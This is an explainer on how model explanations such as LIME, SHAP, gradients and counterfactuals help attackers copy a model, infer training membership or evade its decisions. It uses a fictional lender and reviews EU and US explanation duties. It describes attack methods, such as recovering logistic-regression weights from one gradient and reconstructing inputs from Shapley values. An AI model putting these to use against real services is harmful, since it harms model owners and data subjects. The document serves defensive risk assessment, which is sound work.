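# Model explanations as an aid to model extraction, membership inference and evasion

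## How explanations are made and what an attacker can want from them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction that a separate method computes after training. Such methods exist because many of the most accurate models, including large neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. An explanation replaces the full calculation with a few weighted features, a map of the pixels that mattered, or a similar case that would have received a different prediction. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three uses for people affected by a decision: understanding it, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better one.

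An explanation also reveals information about the model and sometimes about its training data. An outsider may use this information to copy the model, find out whose records it was trained on, or cause it to make a wrong decision. How much the information helps depends first on the mathematical content of the explanation.

A fictional lender uses a model that computes a score between 0 and 1 from 14 features of each applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments and ten others). The lender approves applicants who score 0.5 or more. Applicants receive the decision and an explanation, but not the score or the model. Anyone can apply through the web form, and one person can submit many applications with made-up figures. The lender's model is called the target model, each application is a query, and an attacker is someone who sends queries in order to copy, probe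 or fool the model.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the ability to submit inputs to a model and read its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly in the neighbourhood of one input. For a single applicant it works like this:

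1. Generate several thousand variants of the applicant's record by changing some of the features.
2. Submit every variant to the target model and note the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, larger for variants close to the original record.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores. This is the local model, and its coefficients are the explanation.

As a formula, the explanation of input $x$ is

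$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the target model, $g$ is a candidate local model from a family $G$ of simple models, $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ is the same variant written as a row of ones and zeros for "kept" and "changed". The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ grows. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any local model with more than $K$ features, which caps the length of the explanation. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so LIME first picks $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that drives most coefficients to zero, then refits those $K$ by least squares. With 5,000 variants and a forest of 1,000 trees, the procedure took under three seconds on a laptop.

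For tabular data like the lender's, the public LIME software takes some further steps, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyze mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a reference dataset. To make a variant, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from inside it. A feature counts as "kept" if its value falls in the applicant's own bin, so the coefficient on income measures the effect of having an income in that bin rather than in another. The software generates 5,000 variants by default. It gives a variant with $k$ features outside the applicant's bins the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where Garreau and von Luxburg give $\nu^2$ as 0.75 times the number of features.

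A two-feature case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the lender used only income and debt, and an applicant's income is in the lowest quarter and debt in the highest. With two features, $\nu^2$ is 1.5, so the weights are 1, $e^{-1/3}\approx 0.72$ and $e^{-2/3}\approx 0.51$. The target model's average scores are made up for this example, and the remaining values are calculated from them.

| Income bin | Debt bin | Variants, of 5,000 | Weight of each | Average score, target model | Score, local model |
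|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | about 312 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| kept | changed | about 938 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| changed | kept | about 938 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| changed | changed | about 2,812 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Low income costs the applicant 0.30 when debt stays high (0.20 against 0.50) and 0.40 when debt changes (0.40 against 0.80). Variants with debt kept hold about 32% of the total weight, so the income coefficient comes out at $0.32\times(-0.30)+0.68\times(-0.40)\approx-0.37$. The same calculation for debt gives $-0.27$, and the fitted local model is

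$$g(z')=0.79-0.37\,z'_{\text{income}}-0.27\,z'_{\text{debt}} .$$

The applicant learns that income counted against her more than debt did. However, the local model puts her score at 0.15, while the target model averages 0.20. The local model adds separate effects for income and debt, so it cannot reproduce the interaction between them in the target model.

LIME returns a short list of signed coefficients, each tied to a range of a feature. Two results from Garreau and von Luxburg matter for anyone trying to learn about the model from such lists. First, if the target model is linear, the coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. Second, the explanation depends on the applicant's record only through its bins, so two applicants whose values fall in the same quartile for all 14 features get the same explanation,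 again apart from noise. Fourteen features with four bins each still make about 268 million combinations. The noise arises because step 1 draws at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output.

### SHAP

SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which economists devised for splitting a joint payoff among players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, among others, had already used it to explain the predictions of models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods, LIME among them, share one additive form, and they proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the common measure that such methods approximate. With $F$ the set of all features, feature $i$ receives

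$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The value $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the bracket is the change in that output when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. A feature's share is therefore its average contribution over all orderings.

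The four averages from the LIME example show the difference, if a changed bin stands for an absent feature. Adding income first moves the score from 0.80 to 0.40, and adding it after debt moves the score from 0.50 to 0.20, so income's average contribution is $-0.35$. The same calculation gives debt $-0.25$. The two sum to $-0.60$, the full change from 0.80 to 0.20. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with this property that also gives absent features zero and never lowers a feature's credit when its contribution grows. LIME's default weights do not guarantee local accuracy, as the 0.15 in the table illustrates. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. It usually samples feature groups, since 14 features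 already form 16,384 of them.

An additive explanation consists of a base value and one signed number per feature, which together sum to the model's output. A lender that publishes all of these numbers for its score therefore also reveals the score, even if it meant to withhold it.

An explanation depends heavily on how the method fills in absent features. It can borrow values from a set of reference records or average over the values that are likely given the features present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. The reference records often come from the training data, in which case other people's records are used directly to compute the numbers that one applicant receives.

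### Gradient explanations

For a model with smooth outputs, such as a neural network, the simplest attribution is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature:

$$M(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A gradient explanation is a vector with one slope per feature. Each slope measures how fast the score would change if that feature changed slightly. In a linear model, the slopes are the model's weights and are the same at every input. In an image classifier, there is one slope per pixel value, and developers usually display the slopes as a heat map. Unlike LIME, a direct gradient requires access to the model's internals, so the lender would have to compute it and hand it over.

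Raw gradients have two known weaknesses, and each has prompted a variant. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero, because the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and is flat from $x=1$ onward. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, though the feature alone produced the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input:

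$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The slope is 1 over the first half of the path from baseline 0 to input 2 and 0 over the second half, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, the method takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

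The other weakness is that the slope at one pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results. Noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked well on the images tested, and there was little further change beyond 50 samples. The output is still a vector of slopes, but it now describes a small neighbourhood around the input rather than a single point.

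These attributions can disagree even when all of them are correct. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature differs from the baseline. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods over four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. "The model returns feature weights" is therefore too loose a description of what an attacker receives in a security test, and the description should include the method and its settings.

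### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A counterfactual is an input close to the one explained that receives a different decision. Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a point they search for an input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),$$

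where $y'$ is the output wanted and $d$ is a measure of distance. The first term pushes the output toward $y'$, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is near enough. The second term holds $x'$ close to the original.

The choice of distance affects which changes an explanation suggests. On data about law students, Wachter and colleagues looked for the change that would give each student an exactly average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the change for one student was a drop in earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5, with the entrance exam score almost the same. They preferred a distance that adds up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. With that distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. The suggested change then tends to involve few features, which makes it easier to put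 into a sentence.

A counterfactual is itself an input, returned with the model's decision on it, whereas an attribution is a set of numbers about an input. The counterfactual also lies close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's decision changes. For the lender, the boundary consists of the records that score exactly 0.5, with refusals on one side and approvals on the other. With two features it would be a curve on a chart, and with 14 it is a surface in 14-dimensional space. A search for the nearest approved record stops as soon as it has crossed that surface. When Wachter and colleagues searched for records that a diabetes model would give a risk score of 0.5, the three examples they printed all scored 0.51.

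The other explanations describe the boundary less directly. A gradient points in the direction the score rises fastest, which at the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. LIME's local model is a linear approximation to the score around one applicant. If she is near the boundary, it also approximates the boundary there.

### Copying the model

Model extraction means building a copy of the target model from its outputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined the problem in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their attacker can send queries but does not know the model's parameters or training data, and tries to match the model with as few queries as possible. Success is usually measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the target model agree. Fidelity depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on records resembling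 the training data and on points spread evenly over the whole input space. A copy of the lender's model could agree with the original on most realistic applicants but often disagree on combinations of values that nobody would submit.

Extraction mainly harms the owner's investment. Collecting loan histories and training a model costs money, but a rival who copies the model pays only for the queries. Where a company sells predictions by the query, a customer with a copy stops paying. A copy also helps with other attacks, since its holder can study it without limit and without being noticed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies extraction as a privacy attack, but Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out in *SoK*, a systematic review of explanation-based attacks, that strictly it threatens the model's confidentiality and not any person's privacy.

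An attacker can do all of this without an explanation. If the lender's model were a logistic regression and the form returned exact scores, each score would give one linear equation in the 14 weights and the constant term, so 15 well-chosen queries would normally be enough to solve for them all. Decision trees take more work. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on a public German credit dataset and extracted it with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. Figures like these are the baseline for any claim that explanations make extraction easier.

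### Finding out whose records trained it

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the target model's training data. The attacker already has the record, so they learn only that the person is in the dataset, but that can be serious. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, where membership discloses the diagnosis. Similarly, if the invented lender trained its model only on customers who had fallen behind on a loan, membership would disclose that a customer had fallen behind.

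The attack is possible because models tend to behave differently on the records they were trained on. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, on those records. The model learns patterns that hold for other records too, along with quirks of the training records. A model that has learned many of these quirks is overfitted. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the amount of overfitting as the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records.

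Suppose the lender's model is right about 98% of its training records and 85% of new ones. An attacker who knows how a loan turned out can use the crude rule of labeling a record a member whenever the model is right about it. The rule catches 98% of members but also mislabels 85% of non-members. Yeom and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here is 0.13, the same as the gap in accuracy. But an attack that mislabels 85% of non-members is little use against any one person, so it also makes sense to measure how many members an attack finds when it may mislabel only 1% or 0.1% of non-members.

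Better membership inference attacks use more of the model's output than whether its prediction is correct. Shokri, Stronati and their co-authors trained shadow models to imitate the target model, using similar data, so they knew exactly which records were in each shadow model's training set. They then trained a classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs, and applied it to the target. Against models trained on retail purchases, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for models built with Google's service and 74% for those built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

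Overfitting also affects where the decision boundary lies. Training pushes the boundary away from the training points, as Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) describe in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, so members tend to lie further from it than comparable non-members do. An explanation that discloses how close a record is to the boundary could therefore disclose something about membership. Membership inference can also succeed when the gap between training and test accuracy is small. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, by constructing a training procedure that hardly overfits but still lets an attacker who knows the trick determine membership.

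### Getting a wrong decision

Evasion means changing an input so that the deployed model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied evasion of security systems, where the people under inspection have an incentive to adapt. The harm is a wrong decision, such as a filter passing malware or a lender approving a loan that will not be repaid.

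The search for an evading input can be the same as the search for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues note that, given a suitable distance measure, the smallest change to an image that alters its classification is also a counterfactual. The typical results differ, because evasion of image classifiers tends to spread tiny changes over many pixels, while a useful counterfactual changes a few features by a visible amount. For the lender, the difference between evasion and legitimate use of a counterfactual depends on what the applicant does. Someone who learns that an income of £45,000 would bring approval can find a better-paid job or falsely enter 45,000 on the form. The better-paid job may well make approval the right decision, but the false entry leaves the risk of default unchanged.

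An attacker may also extract a model to help evade it. Gradient-based searches do not work directly on decision trees and forests, because their outputs change in steps. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks of this kind, notes that an attacker can instead run the search on a smooth stand-in for the model. This stand-in can be a copy trained on the target model's outputs.

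### How the concern arose

By the end of 2017, all four kinds of explanation and the attacks were known, but they were studied separately. In 2018 Smitha Milli and colleagues made the first connection by asking whether gradient explanations let an outsider reconstruct a model. In 2019 Shokri, Strobel and Zick asked whether explanations reveal information about training data. This had become a practical question because Google, Microsoft and IBM had all added explanation toolkits to their machine-learning products. In 2020 Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs studied extraction through counterfactuals, and the UK's data protection regulator listed membership inference as a threat in its guidance on auditing AI. Studies in 2021 examined models used in computer security and attackers who start with no data of their own. By August 2026 Oksuz and colleagues had collected 25 studies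 that use explanations against a model or its data: 13 on extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstructing private records, with one study counted in two of these categories.

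## Finding out what has to be explained, and to whom

A deployer that discloses more than the law requires can stop if the extra detail helps attackers, but it has much less freedom over what the law does require. For each legal duty, it needs to know who can claim an explanation and how much detail they can claim. For security, it also needs to know whether the law ever requires numeric weights and whether anyone can demand explanations for inputs they have made up. An attacker solving for the weights of a logistic regression, for example, needs exact numbers and freely chosen inputs.

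Suppose the fictional lender does business in the EU and the United States, and its model decides most applications without human involvement.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the lender's web form is covered.

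Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide the same kind of information without being asked.

A decision can still fall under these rules when an employee signs off on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which the law firm Arthur Cox recounts in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency that sells scores may therefore owe an explanation even when a bank sends the refusal.

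The right covers a person's own data, and according to the GDPR's preamble, people should be able to exercise it "at reasonable intervals". The wording doesn't require the lender to explain a stream of invented applications, so the lender already does more than the GDPR requires by explaining whatever anyone types into its form.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much detail "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more. It lost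 in 2019 but still gave her no further information. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the 2019 decision, and the court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said the agency had to provide at least CK's data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she received on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. Anyone who received all this would have the model without needing to extract it.

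The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, one that let her understand which of her data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

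That suggestion closely resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The lender could write to a refused applicant, "With debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000, we would have approved this loan." The Court's wording could also mean an account of every important feature and how far each would have to change, which would disclose more of the decision boundary. The judges left the court in Vienna to decide what was sufficient.

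Some lawyers read the ruling as more demanding. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *ECJ on scoring* (2025), summarizes it as a duty to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. This is hard to reconcile with the judges' view that a formula by itself is not a sufficient explanation, and with the regulators' guidelines they cited, under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. However, the judges did not bar people from ever obtaining a formula. The better reading is that the GDPR creates no general duty to hand over numeric weights, but that a court could order more in a particular dispute.

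The words "actually applied" matter for a lender that uses post-hoc explanations. The Vienna court suspected that the profile behind the refusal differed from the result that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK. The Court of Justice held that, if so, the agency had to explain how it reached the profile behind the refusal. LIME only approximates a model, and attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. A lender that sends out the top features from one method should first check that they drove the decision, since a plausible but wrong list would probably not satisfy the duty to explain.

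An EU legislative package proposes amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A credit model's weights could well qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret.

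The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The balancing may limit what the person receives but should not end in a refusal to provide any information. The lender can therefore start by withholding its weights from an applicant. If the applicant disputes this, the lender may have to show them to the data protection authority, whose staff are bound by professional secrecy.

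The same procedure applies when an explanation would contain other people's personal data, as in CK's case, where the expert's list of scores would have included other people's. A lender might argue that this extends to membership inference, because an explanation that lets its recipient work out whose records trained the model discloses something about those people. The ruling does not deal with such leakage, so the argument is untested. Measurements from the lender's own model would strengthen it.

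The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection warns more directly that some methods of making models explainable can unintentionally make privacy attacks easier. The Commissioner treats this as a trade-off for organizations to assess and document, not as a general reason to refuse explanations.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when three conditions hold:

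- The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms.

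Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a decision by a loan officer who looks at the model's score and then makes up her own mind. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little for applicants whom the model refuses automatically. A scholarly contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical impact. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention weights, formulas or explanations for hypothetical inputs.

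On a plain reading of the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although a later change to the Act makes this less clear. An Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) then postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. However, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the general date of application as unchanged.

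Some summaries suggest a later start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, states broadly that obligations for Annex III systems take effect on 2 December 2027. Two features of the amended Act partly support this reading. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that section applies. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that entered the market or service before the new date, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this also exempts a lender from Article 86 if its model went into service in 2025, until it significantly redesigns the model. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

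Who is right matters little to the lender. Most of its refusals are automatic and fall under the GDPR, and an explanation that meets the GDPR standard should also be enough for the rest.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the duty to explain a credit refusal comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The duty applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. Businesses that apply for credit have similar rights.

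*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, describes how much detail a lender must give. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, notes that the lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

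The CFPB accepts several methods for picking the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those applicants average 40 points for income and 35 for missed payments, and a refused applicant has 28 and 10. She falls short by 12 on income and by 25 on missed payments, so missed payments come first.

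SHAP can do the same calculation. If a model adds up points for each factor, and the reference records are the applicants at or just above the pass mark, her SHAP values are $-12$ and $-25$. In a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points, so the lender has to justify its choice of method more carefully.

The lender can calculate these values internally and send the applicant only the names of the four most important features, rather than the 14 exact numbers in a full SHAP explanation. There are 1,001 ways to choose four features out of 14, so an unordered list carries just under ten bits of information.

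The Fair Credit Reporting Act can also require a lender to disclose the credit score it used in refusing an applicant, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors do not replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal. Before deciding to withhold its own score, a US lender should check whether the score meets the Act's definition of a credit score.

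Some federal guidance on these notices is no longer in force. A 2022 CFPB circular addressed credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, its position was that a lender cannot justify breaking the rules by pointing to technology too complicated or opaque to understand. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents.

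The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B, and the official interpretation contains no exception for complex models. It still requires creditors to give the actual reasons, even if an applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB amended the regulation effective 21 July 2026, but the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) do not concern these notices.

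States can add their own duties. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The lender will probably have to disclose all 14 of an applicant's feature values. That would reveal which features the model uses, but not how much weight it gives them.

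### What the lender would have to send

| Duty | Who can claim it | Explanation that should be enough | Numbers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a solely automated decision | The data used, the main reasons, and a change that would have led to approval | No general duty to give weights |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision that used a high-risk system, if EU law gives no equivalent right | The role of the score in the decision, and the main reasons | None specified |
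| Regulation B | A refused applicant | The names of up to about four features | None |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A refused applicant, where the Act applies | The credit score and its key factors | The credit score |
| Colorado law, from 2027 | A customer denied a loan or new account | The customer's data, with a way to correct it | The customer's own data |

None of these duties requires the lender to provide LIME coefficients, a complete set of SHAP values or a gradient. The US reasons can be a few words taken from the feature names. An EU applicant may need more, and the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested is a point close to the decision boundary. Even the legal minimum can therefore help an attacker, although the lender would owe it only to real applicants and only about their own data.

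## Describing what the interface gives away and setting a fair baseline

Before testing how much an explanation helps an attacker, the lender needs to write down who the attacker is, what they already have and what the form sends back. Otherwise the lender may test an attack nobody could carry out, or blame the explanation for damage an attacker could have done with the decisions alone.

Oksuz and colleagues propose a format for this in their September 2026 systematization. They found that the 25 studies they collected used the same labels for very different attackers, which made the results hard to compare. Their threat description has six parts:

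$$\mathcal{T}=\langle G,\,K_M,\,O,\,A_E,\,K_D,\,Q\rangle$$

- $G$ is the attacker's goal and the asset at risk, such as the secrecy of the model.
- $K_M$ is what the attacker knows about the model, such as its type or parameters.
- $O$ is the prediction output, such as a decision or a score.
- $A_E$ is how the attacker gets an explanation.
- $K_D$ is the attacker's other data and knowledge, such as records similar to the training data.
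- $Q$ is the number of queries, and whether the attacker can choose each one in light of earlier answers.

### What "black-box" leaves out

Researchers usually classify attackers by their access to the model. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, gives the conventional definitions. A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's parameters and can only query it, while a white-box attacker knows all the parameters. Gray-box settings lie in between.

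These definitions concern the model's internals and don't specify what the interface returns. The lender could reply to an application in any of the following ways, and the access would still be black-box.

| Reply | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Decision only | One bit |
| Decision and the names of four features | Just under ten bits more |
| Decision and a counterfactual | A second record with its decision, close to the decision boundary |
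| Decision and a full SHAP explanation | A base value and 14 numbers, which sum to the score |
| Decision and a gradient | 14 slopes |

If the lender's model were a logistic regression, adding the gradient to the score would cut the queries needed to solve for its parameters from about 15 to one. The gradient is the model's weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score, so the attacker can divide by $p(1-p)$ to get the weights and then solve for the constant.

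Oksuz and colleagues argue that "black-box" understates the access of an attacker who receives gradients, while "white-box" wrongly implies that the attacker can read the parameters. They therefore record knowledge of the model separately from what the interface returns.

### Five ways to get an explanation

The simplest way for an attacker to get an explanation is to submit a record for the operator to explain, as with the lender's form. Attacks that copy a model from its counterfactuals generally get their explanations this way.

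An attacker can also compute an explanation without the operator's help, either by submitting enough variants of one application and running LIME on the answers, or by training a copy of the model and explaining the copy. In a study by Anli Yan and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers copying image classifiers kept part of the advantage of returned explanations when they derived the explanations themselves. The lender therefore can't prevent this just by removing explanations from its form, although thousands of near-identical loan applications would be conspicuous and yes-or-no answers would produce a rough local model.

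Explanations can also leak after the lender has sent them. An applicant may post hers online, or a thief may take it from the lender's storage. Limiting queries does little to prevent this. The leaked explanation may reveal the applicant's own data even if the model was not trained on her record.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, reconstructed people's inputs from reports that contained Shapley values but not the inputs themselves. Their attacker queries the service with other records, trains a small neural network to predict inputs from Shapley values, and applies it to the victim's report. With 100 queries and a supply of realistic records, the attacker reconstructed values with an average error of about 10% of each feature's range. An attacker without such records could still recover at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%.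 In a test on income data, the average error was 0.077 with Shapley values and 0.188 with LIME, against 0.193 for guessing. This is weak evidence that LIME is safe, because the attack was designed for Shapley values. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people who receive explanations are at risk, as well as those whose records trained the model.

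Some explanations are available only to insiders. One is self-influence, which measures how much a training record affects the model's loss on that same record. Computing it requires access to the model and its training information. Gilad Cohen and Raja Giryes used it for membership inference. An employee or auditor might be able to do the same to the lender's model, but Cohen and Giryes's results are a poor guide to the risk from the web form.

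Finally, a company may publish a simple model that imitates the target model as a whole, such as a small decision tree summarizing how the lender decides. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Francesca Naretto and colleagues found that such a model can reveal more about membership than the original does. Once people download the tree, the lender can't limit how often they query it.

One attack can combine several of these routes. The attacker in Luo and colleagues' study learns from the interface and then uses a leaked report. A threat description should therefore say who sends the queries, whose data the explanation concerns and who the attacker is, because these may be three different people.

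### What commercial services return

Google and Amazon both run cloud services that return explanations with predictions, although both now direct customers to open-source software instead. Google's service, Vertex Explainable AI, responds to a request for an explanation with the prediction and a score for each feature, measured against a baseline, according to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*. For models that customers train themselves, Google Cloud lists three methods: Integrated Gradients, XRAI for images, and an approximation of Shapley values that samples between 1 and 50 orderings of the features. Google Cloud stopped adding capabilities to the service on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027.

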